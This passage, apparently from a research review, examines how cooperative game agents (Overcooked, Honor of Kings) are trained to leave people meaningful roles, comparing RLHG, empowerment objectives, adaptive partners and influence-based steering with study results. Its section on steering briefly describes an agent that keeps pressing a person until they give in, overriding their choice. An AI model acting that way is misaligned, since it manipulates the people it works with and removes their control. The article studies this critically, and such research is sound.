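| Single Play | Nothing | 7.23 | 5.47 | 3 |
| User Control | Carried out spoken commands | 5.59 | 6.16 | 10 |
| Discussion | Proposed a plan, then shared the work | 5.06 | 5.89 | 11 |
| Agent Play | Solved the puzzle by itself | 3.69 | 2.61 | 0 |

Agent Play required the least work and was by far the worst experience. Some participants felt it was "not really a game", and one said they didn't know what they should be doing. The mode removed the player's contribution, choices and chance to improve all at once, and the companion didn't respond to the player either, so the study can't show which of these things participants missed.

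User Control is closer to directing the agent without cooking. The player worked out the solution and could leave the pushing to the companion. User Control had the highest average experience score, so people can enjoy directing, at least for one short puzzle. Some players still found the companion more like a tool than part of the game. In Discussion, players could plan with the companion, but it took three to five seconds to reply, and one player thought they could have finished sooner without the talking.

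### If the agent would do better alone

One objection to protecting meaningful human roles is that a team may do better without people. McDonald and Gonzalez's self-play agent, for example, delivered far more soup with a copy of itself than with a person. *Controllable Complementarity* acknowledges that teams of people and AI may often do worse than AI alone, and suggests that people might then take part to satisfy their own preferences, particularly where little is at stake.

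In a game, wanting to play is a good enough reason to have a role, since nobody is worse off if the kitchen delivers five soups instead of seven. Zhang, Zhao and Simeone write that effort is part of the value of a game, while at work it is a drawback. But players don't value all effort equally. One participant in their study wanted a companion to take over the repetitive daily tasks in Genshin Impact. People in the Overcooked experiment also enjoyed a partner more when the team scored more, so many would presumably accept a smaller part if the team was losing badly.

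The objection is much stronger when only the result counts. If a kitchen is feeding people after an earthquake and the agent alone would feed more of them, the cook's wish to take part is a poor reason to feed fewer. Inventing a job for the cook, such as handing plates to an agent that doesn't need them, would waste the cook's time, and a cook who finds out may feel deceived as well as useless.

A comparison between an agent working alone and one working with a person has to cover everything that matters about the result. In a cooking game, the agent that delivers the most soup may not account for people who can't eat it. Someone still has to decide what the kitchen should make, and that person may contribute a great deal without cooking. The claim that the agent does better alone should also hold when things go wrong and in unfamiliar kitchens, since an average over ordinary games can hide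 rare failures.

If a job also matters because it gives the cook a living or a sense of purpose, an employer might accept somewhat less output for the cook's sake, as many already do when they make work safer or less monotonous. A team score can't determine how much less, because that depends on values.

The third kind of task is one where people must be able to take over if the agent fails. Here a role can be worth having even if it lowers today's score, because it keeps the person in practice. Suppose that giving the person real cooking to do costs c soups on every shift when the agent works. On a fraction f of shifts the agent breaks down, and the person cooks alone. They then deliver s soups if they are in practice and u if they aren't. The role increases the average output if

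f(s − u) > (1 − f)c.

With s = 8, u = 3 and c = 1, the role is worthwhile if the agent breaks down on more than one shift in six. An agent that unreliable may not be worth using at all. But if the loss from an unpractised person were equivalent to 99 soups, the role would be worthwhile if the agent broke down on more than one shift in a hundred. The argument is therefore strongest where failures are rare but cause very large losses.

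The need to preserve a person's skill supports only roles that exercise that skill. Someone who delivers every soup gets no practice at cooking, however much they enjoy delivering. Cooking without the agent for an hour a week might preserve the person's skill while reducing the team's reward less than a permanent share of the work would. Regular sessions alone would also show whether the person could still do the job.

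### From short games to working life

These experiments can reasonably show whether people notice a difference between two partners, but they are a much weaker guide to what someone would want from a job. The rounds in the first *Controllable Complementarity* experiment lasted 45 seconds. In the second, participants earned a bonus for each dish and knew they would soon be finished. People can easily tolerate a dull role under those conditions, and they may enjoy a set of controls mainly because it is new.

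Improvement is probably the source of meaning that short studies capture least well. A player has little reason to care whether an agent leaves them room to learn a game they may never play again, but a trainee cook has good reason to care about getting room to learn. There is evidence that people's performance can stall when they work with a dominant AI, but it also comes from sessions too short to show what happens to a skill over years. Attig and colleagues acknowledge that none of their three studies examined a genuine long-term partnership, and they recommend following the same people over time.

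Pay and status could also change what people value. Players disliked falling far behind an agent's score, but a worker whose pay depends on that score might mind much more, while one with a fixed salary might be glad to do less. Workers also have colleagues, managers and responsibility for mistakes, and they can't easily choose another partner after each round.

Even other laboratory studies may differ too much for their findings to carry over. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026), Hughes and Habli reviewed 53 papers that described experiments on human-AI teams. They classified the teams by whether members could swap roles, who led, how they communicated and how their tasks depended on each other. Five types covered most of the studies:

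| Type | How the team works | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | The AI advises and one person decides | 18 |
| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more members with different roles work closely together | 11 |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | One person and one AI need each other's different abilities | 6 |
| Paired equanimity | One person and one AI share the same role and the lead | 4 |
| Group equanimity | Three or more members share the same role and the lead | 3 |

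Hughes and Habli argue that findings about one type are unlikely to transfer to another. Someone who checks an AI's advice already makes the final decision, so a study of how two cooks share the lead offers them little guidance. The review included only papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, and one researcher classified them, so its counts are a rough picture of the field.

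The distinction also matters within Overcooked. The review classifies its two Overcooked studies as forced dependency with the person in charge. A standard game in Cramped Room seems closer to paired equanimity, since either cook can do every job and neither leads. Forced Coordination gives the cooks different jobs but also has no leader. A finding about who should lead in one layout may not hold in another, let alone in a restaurant where the head cook has worked for ten years.

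## Training agents to leave room for a human contribution

A designer who wants an agent to leave people worthwhile work can change the partners the agent trains with, or change the reward to cover more than the team's result. Some changes to the reward target events in the kitchen, such as a bonus for useful handovers or adjustable rewards for particular jobs. Others tie the agent's reward to what the person achieves or is able to achieve.

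### Rewarding the human's gains

*Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains its method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain (RLHG), with an example. An agent and a person are on either side of an obstacle that only the agent can move, and there is a coin to collect. The agent can push the obstacle aside and take the coin, or pull it back so that the person can take it. The team gets the coin either way.

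They developed it for Honor of Kings, a game in which two teams of five fight to destroy the crystal in each other's base. When they asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a match, more voted for a high MVP score, which rates individual performance, than for winning. Players also wanted to take part in team fights, have highlights such as killing several opponents in quick succession, and collect resources. The researchers turned these four personal goals into a human reward. For example, the person earns 1 point for a kill, loses 1 for dying and earns 2 for a highlight.

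The obvious next step is to add this reward to the agent's own and maximise

J = V + αV_H,

where V is the expected reward for the task, V_H is the expected human reward and α is a weight. The trouble is that a good player reaches many of these goals without help, and the agent then receives reward for doing nothing useful. An agent trained this way followed its human proxy around for the entire game, to help it join fights and get highlights. The proxy did better on its personal goals, but the team won far fewer games. The win rate was so low that the researchers left this agent out of their test with people.

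RLHG tries to separate the agent's help from what the person would have achieved anyway:

1. The researchers take an agent that already plays to win and freeze it. It plays alongside a human proxy, and a neural network learns to predict how much human reward the proxy will go on to collect from each situation s. This prediction is the baseline, V₀(s).
2. A copy of the agent then trains further with the proxy. The gain from an action a is Δ(s, a) = E[G | s, a] − V₀(s), where G is the human reward collected from then on.
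3. Another network learns Δ̂(s), the average of the gains that are above zero.
4. The program makes an action more or less likely according to A(s, a) + α[Δ(s, a) − Δ̂(s)], where A measures how much the action helps with the original task.

Suppose the human proxy normally collects 10 points from some situation. If it still collects 10 while the agent stands nearby, the gain is zero. If the agent clears a path and the proxy collects 13, the gain is 3. That is 1 more than the average positive gain, assumed here to be 2. Gao and colleagues set the weight α to 2, so clearing the path adds 2 to the agent's learning signal. They left the human proxy out of half of the training games so that the agent would keep its skill at winning.

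In this type of training, subtracting a number that depends on the situation but not on the action leaves the average update unchanged. V₀ and Δ̂ are both such numbers, so subtracting them can't fully explain why this works. Gao and colleagues also mention filtering out actions that bring no gain, which could make a real difference if they applied the filter to the policy update. Otherwise the improvement presumably comes from steadier learning with a limited number of games.

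### More participation and slightly fewer wins

Half of the 30 players in the human test were in the top 1% of players and half in the top 30%. Each played 20 matches with four agents as teammates, without knowing whether these were the original version or the one retrained with RLHG. The opponents were always four original agents and a human proxy.

| | High-level players: original | High-level players: RLHG | General-level players: original | General-level players: RLHG |
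|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| Participation rate | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.1 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Resources | 5.3 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.8 |
| Gaming experience, out of 5 | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
| Overall preference, out of 5 | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

General-level players with the RLHG agent did better on all four personal goals than high-level players with the original agent. People also clearly preferred the RLHG agent, although they earned $2 for each win on top of $5 per match.

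The drop in wins is less certain than the percentages suggest. They are consistent with 150 matches in each column, which would mean 70 wins instead of 78 for the high-level players and 45 instead of 51 for the others. Differences that small could easily be chance. But the RLHG agent also won slightly less often in simulated tests of 10,000 games per agent, and raising α lowered the win rate further, so the drop is probably real.

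The preference ratings may exaggerate the benefit. Before playing, participants read that their agent teammates would assist them with their individual goals. The original agent had no training to do so, so some of its low ratings may reflect disappointment.

A higher participation rate also doesn't show that the person had more say. The rate can go up because agents bring the fight to wherever the person is, and the RLHG agent did follow its human proxy more than the original agent did. Better evidence comes from a clear case of the RLHG agent not taking over. In one match, the original agent competed with a participant for a monster that yields resources. In the same kind of situation, the RLHG agent left the monster to the participant.

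Still, the team didn't win more often when people participated more. The players took a larger part in the match and apparently enjoyed it more, but there is no sign that the result depended more on them. The reward is also based on the assumption that everyone shares the four goals. Someone who likes to support the team quietly might find it tiresome to have four agents arranging highlights for them.

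To adjust the balance between winning and personal goals, the researchers suggest that the agent can help with personal goals only when its estimate of the team's chance of winning is above a threshold, and play to win otherwise. In tests with the human proxy, a higher threshold led to more wins and less progress on personal goals. In principle, a player could choose the threshold.

### Rewarding what the human could do

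RLHG needs a list of human goals. Empowerment objectives avoid this by rewarding the agent when the person's actions can make more difference to what happens next. The measure dates from 2005 and has an exact definition:

E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s),

where A is a sequence of the person's actions, S_T is the state T timesteps later, and I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one tells you about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions. If nothing happens by chance, E is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can bring about. A cook who can reach two squares has 1 bit of empowerment. If an agent moves a crate and the cook can then reach eight, the cook has 3 bits.

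Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, brought this idea to agents that assist people, and tested it with real users. Their agent's reward is

R = R_original + c × E_human,

where R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight on the human's empowerment.

In one test, four blocks enclosed a simulated person, and only the agent could move the blocks. The agent with the empowerment reward freed the person to reach their goal in all 100 trials, in an average of 4.8 steps. Another agent guessed the person's goal from a short list. When the true goal was on the list, this agent also succeeded every time, in an average of 2.57 steps. When it wasn't, the success rate fell to 55%. The agent sometimes put a block on the goal, and the person could then only wait beside it.

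Du and colleagues also had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with a copilot that shared the controls but couldn't see the landing site. The copilot received a bonus based on a rough substitute for empowerment, the spread of positions the craft could reach in ten random continuations. With this bonus, the rate of successful landings rose from 17% to 33% (p < 0.0001). People rated their agreement that they had sufficient control at 4.7 out of 7, compared with 3.6 without the bonus, but this difference was not significant after a correction for the number of questions (p = 0.175), so it is unclear whether the bonus made them feel more in control.

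When c was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. A craft in the air can still go to many places, while one that has landed can't, so a reward for keeping options open can discourage using any of them. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives the more familiar example of a family with a child, which has fewer choices of holiday, though nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children.

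### Empowerment in the kitchen and beyond

That later work measures effective empowerment, the information that the person's actions carry about the future when they act as they actually do, not as they might. A neural network can estimate this from recorded play, which makes the method practical in Overcooked. The human was a proxy, and these were the average scores:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Guessing the human's reward | Method of Du and colleagues | Random agent |
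|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The agent did best in all three kitchens, but the other two methods were weak. A random agent beat them both in Cramped Room. The comparison didn't include an agent trained on the ordinary shared reward, so it doesn't show how many soups the team gave up.

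In Coordination Ring, the agent waited for the simulated human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, even though filling another, nearly full pot would probably have produced a soup sooner. Unlike the self-play agent that ignored the bottom pot, this agent followed the human's lead, which lets a person's choice affect what the team does. But nobody has shown that a real person would notice or like this, since the experiments included no people.

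Effective empowerment can also be lower for people with settled habits than for people who press keys at random, because an action can't carry more information than there is uncertainty about which action the person will take. Someone who always chooses to deliver the soup is completely predictable at that moment, so their effective empowerment there is zero, however much they value the job.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, turn predictability to a different use. Their assistant suggests computer code and stops where the programmer has a decision to make. To build training examples, a language model reads code that people have written and finds the longest continuation that satisfies

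−log p(continuation | code so far) < η,

where p is the probability the model gives to that continuation and η is a threshold. The assistant learns to write this predictable stretch and leave the rest. It learns from existing text, not from a team reward.

In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative (p = 0.015). It made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. A similar agent in a kitchen might fetch the plate for a finished soup but leave the choice of the next recipe to the person. The weakness of this approach is that predictable choices can still be important. A programmer may care most about the one place where they want to depart from the usual solution, and the model may assign the usual solution a high probability there.

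Giving one person more influence can also take it away from someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander to simulated grids where an agent moved boxes to help a user. They measured the bystander's loss as

D = J_B(reference agent) − J_B(trained agent),

where J_B is the bystander's total effective empowerment over a game. The loss was positive in 27% to 96% of the generated grids, depending on the agent's objective and abilities. More capable agents didn't always do more harm. In a kitchen with two people, the equivalent would be an agent that clears one cook's path by leaving crates in front of the other. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) responds to the wider problem with an objective that combines the power of many people fairly, both across individuals and over time. Somebody still has to decide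 what counts as fair.

### Partners who adapt

NestRL keeps the ordinary reward and changes the agent's partners. Every recipe in its kitchen needs an ingredient from each player, so the person always has a job, but who chooses the recipe is left open.

In their own training with fixed cooks, the partners learned to wait, settling on a recipe after the cook did in 85.5% of games. Trained with these partners, the final agent learned to choose first. It did so in 79.6% of games with new artificial partners, and in those games the partner's first ingredient matched the agent's recipe 84% of the time. Comparison agents trained only with fixed cooks chose first in 23% to 46% of games.

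Training with adaptive partners produced an agent that leads. This keeps both players from waiting for each other, but a person who waits for a signal will usually end up making the dish the agent chose.

The agent behaved more tentatively in a version where each partner could make only some of the recipes. It picked up one ingredient and held it while the partner reacted. Partners responded after a median of 12 timesteps if they could use the ingredient, and 29 if they couldn't. In 61% of games where the agent guessed wrong, it then switched to something the partner could make. Only 21% of those games ended in a delivery, but none did when it failed to switch.

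Biswas and colleagues also measured the effect of the training partners separately from that of the agent's design. When tested with new adaptive partners, their design succeeded in 63% of games after training with fixed cooks and 82% after training with adaptive partners. A rival design, PACE, improved from 56% to 83%. This is good evidence that the change of training partners caused the improvement.

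The human study is less clear on that point because it compared NestRL with PACE in its original form. The 25 participants played ten short games with each agent. Teams delivered the dish in 79.6% of games with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = .024). On a seven-point scale, participants rated NestRL as more adaptive than PACE (4.42 vs. 2.56) and felt less rushed (4.92 vs. 6.64) and less frustrated (4.32 vs. 6.24) when playing with it.

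A delivery counted only if the dish contained the ingredient the participant had picked up. A participant could still follow the agent's choice by waiting until it held a tomato and then picking up the matching carrot. Biswas and colleagues report who went first only for artificial partners, so the higher success rate with people could mean that the agent followed their choices, that they found its choices easy to follow, or both.

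### Steering a team towards a better routine

*Beyond Partner Diversity* changes both the partners and the reward. Its method, influence-based team steering, has three stages.

It first trains five teams of agents, with a bonus for actions that make a teammate more likely to do something useful soon. For agent i, the bonus is the average over its teammates j of

max(q_j − ω_j, 0).

Here ω_j is the predicted chance that teammate j will take the key action within four timesteps, given only the situation, and q_j is the same prediction given agent i's action as well. The key action is the one that should change the kitchen most. If putting an onion within reach raises the chance from 0.4 to 0.7, the bonus is 0.3 before weighting. Another bonus keeps the five teams different from each other.

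Next, a program learns to recognise which of the five teams a stretch of play most resembles. In the last stage, the final agent earns a steering reward when play comes to resemble the better teams:

r_steer = max(Q_later − Q_now, 0), with Q = Σ p(m) S(m),

where p(m) is the estimated resemblance to team m, S(m) is that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1, and "later" is ten timesteps on. If Q rises from 0.48 to 0.72, the steering reward is 0.24, and the agent receives half of that on top of the usual reward.

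The researchers also tried a direct bonus for handovers in a three-player kitchen called Pipeline, where items have to pass along a chain. Agents with the handover bonus scored 48.0, compared with 105.1 for agents with no bonus and 155.5 for agents with the influence bonus. Some runs with the handover bonus got stuck passing items back and forth. The interdependence bonus that Biswas and colleagues tried excludes such loops, a precaution that looks essential given these results.

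Thirty people took part in the human study. Ten played alone with an agent, and twenty played in pairs that shared an agent. They played in Forced Coordination, Pipeline and Asymmetric Advantages, without talking. The game waited for everyone's action at each timestep, so the agent couldn't reach the plate first just by being faster.

Each team played with the steering agent, a GAMMA agent and an MEP agent. The steering agent's teams scored reliably higher in four of the twelve comparisons. In Pipeline with one person, they averaged 251.4, against 217.0 for MEP and 173.7 for GAMMA. In Forced Coordination with two people, they averaged 479.1, against 435.1 and 423.0. With only ten teams of each size, the study could have missed smaller differences.

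This study's questionnaire asked about fluency, trust, satisfaction and the division of work, with statements such as "I had to carry the weight to make the team better" and "I was the most important team member". People generally rated the steering agent more favourably than the other two agents on several of these measures, though they trusted human teammates more.

The work-balance ratings are the closest this study comes to measuring a role, but participants rated each agent only once, after all three kitchens, so a good role in one kitchen could hide a poor role in another. Asking whether someone carried the weight also detects too much work better than too little, because a person with nothing to do would disagree with both statements. The researchers recorded complete games, so they could also count the tasks each player did.

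### Is it still the person's choice?

Training an agent to steer people can conflict with training it to empower them. The influence bonus favours actions that make a teammate's next step depend on the agent, whereas empowerment favours those that give the person more influence over what happens later. An agent that is very good at getting people to act efficiently may therefore leave them with less influence over the game than one that waits to see what they want.

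Steering has a reasonable defence. Players who can't talk have to communicate through what they do, and an agent that picks up a tomato early gives its partner useful information. Many people also don't mind which soup they make and may be glad to have the agent choose.

The defence is weaker when the person does mind. In influence-based steering, a routine is good if artificial teams scored well with it. S(m) doesn't account for a person's wish to learn to cook or preference for the slower recipe. The steering reward never falls below zero, so the agent isn't penalised for following that person into a lower-scoring routine, but it earns nothing for doing so and the team delivers fewer soups. *Beyond Partner Diversity* itself warns that such agents could "over-optimize for task reward at the expense of user preferences".

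Whether steering respects a person's choice therefore depends largely on how the agent responds when the person refuses. Suppose the agent leaves onions beside a person who wants to deliver. If the person picks up a plate instead, and the agent takes over the onions within a few seconds, it has made a suggestion. If it keeps supplying onions until the person gives in, the person has no real choice. Researchers could test this by giving participants a private reason to prefer one job, such as a bonus for deliveries, and recording how often they get to do it and how many soups the team loses as a result.

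Asking people whether they liked the agent won't answer this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that people gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them. This shows that people can approve of help that leaves them with less control, although chatting with an assistant is very different from sharing a kitchen. The settings in *Controllable Complementarity* are more transparent, because the person can see what the agent will favour and change it.

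### What the methods reward and what they cost

| Method | What changes in training | Effect on the team's result | Evidence about the human's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHG | Adds reward for human goals beyond a baseline | Win rate 4 to 5 points lower with people | Measured participation, highlights and resources, but not choice |
| Empowerment bonus (2020) | Adds reward for the range of outcomes open to the human | Landings up from 17% to 33% | Asked about control, with no reliable difference |
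| Effective empowerment | Rewards only the influence of the human's actions | Better than the other assistants tested; no comparison with a shared-reward agent | Assumed from the objective; no real people |
| Empowerment for programmers | Trains on predictable stretches of human-written code | No team score in the human study | Measured accepted and deleted suggestions, but not who made the important decisions |
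| NestRL | Same shared reward, with partners who adapt | Deliveries 79.6%, against 52.0% with PACE | The task guaranteed a part; people rated how well the agent adapted |
| Influence-based steering | Adds reward for moving towards high-scoring routines | Reliably higher in 4 of 12 comparisons | Asked about work balance, but did not report shares of the work |

RLHG is the only method in the table with a visible drop in score, but it also faced the hardest comparison. Its baseline was an agent that already played at the level of the top 1% of players, and RLHG retrained that same agent. The other methods were mostly compared with agents that worked poorly with their test partners, so they could improve both the score and the person's position. Once a team has fixed its obvious coordination failures, leaving more for the person to do may start to lower the score, as it seems to have done in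 Honor of Kings.

Training with adaptive partners can teach an agent to notice what someone is doing and respond to it, as long as responding delivers more soup, but it gives the agent no reason to hold back when it could do the job better alone. An added reward can supply that reason, but the agent will then pursue whatever the designer chose to reward, whether that is highlights, open options or resemblance to a successful team. A designer could combine the two approaches by training an RLHG agent with partners who adapt and who differ in what they want. The human goals in its reward would then vary from partner to partner, and the agent would have to learn from each partner's behaviour which part of the work to leave to them.
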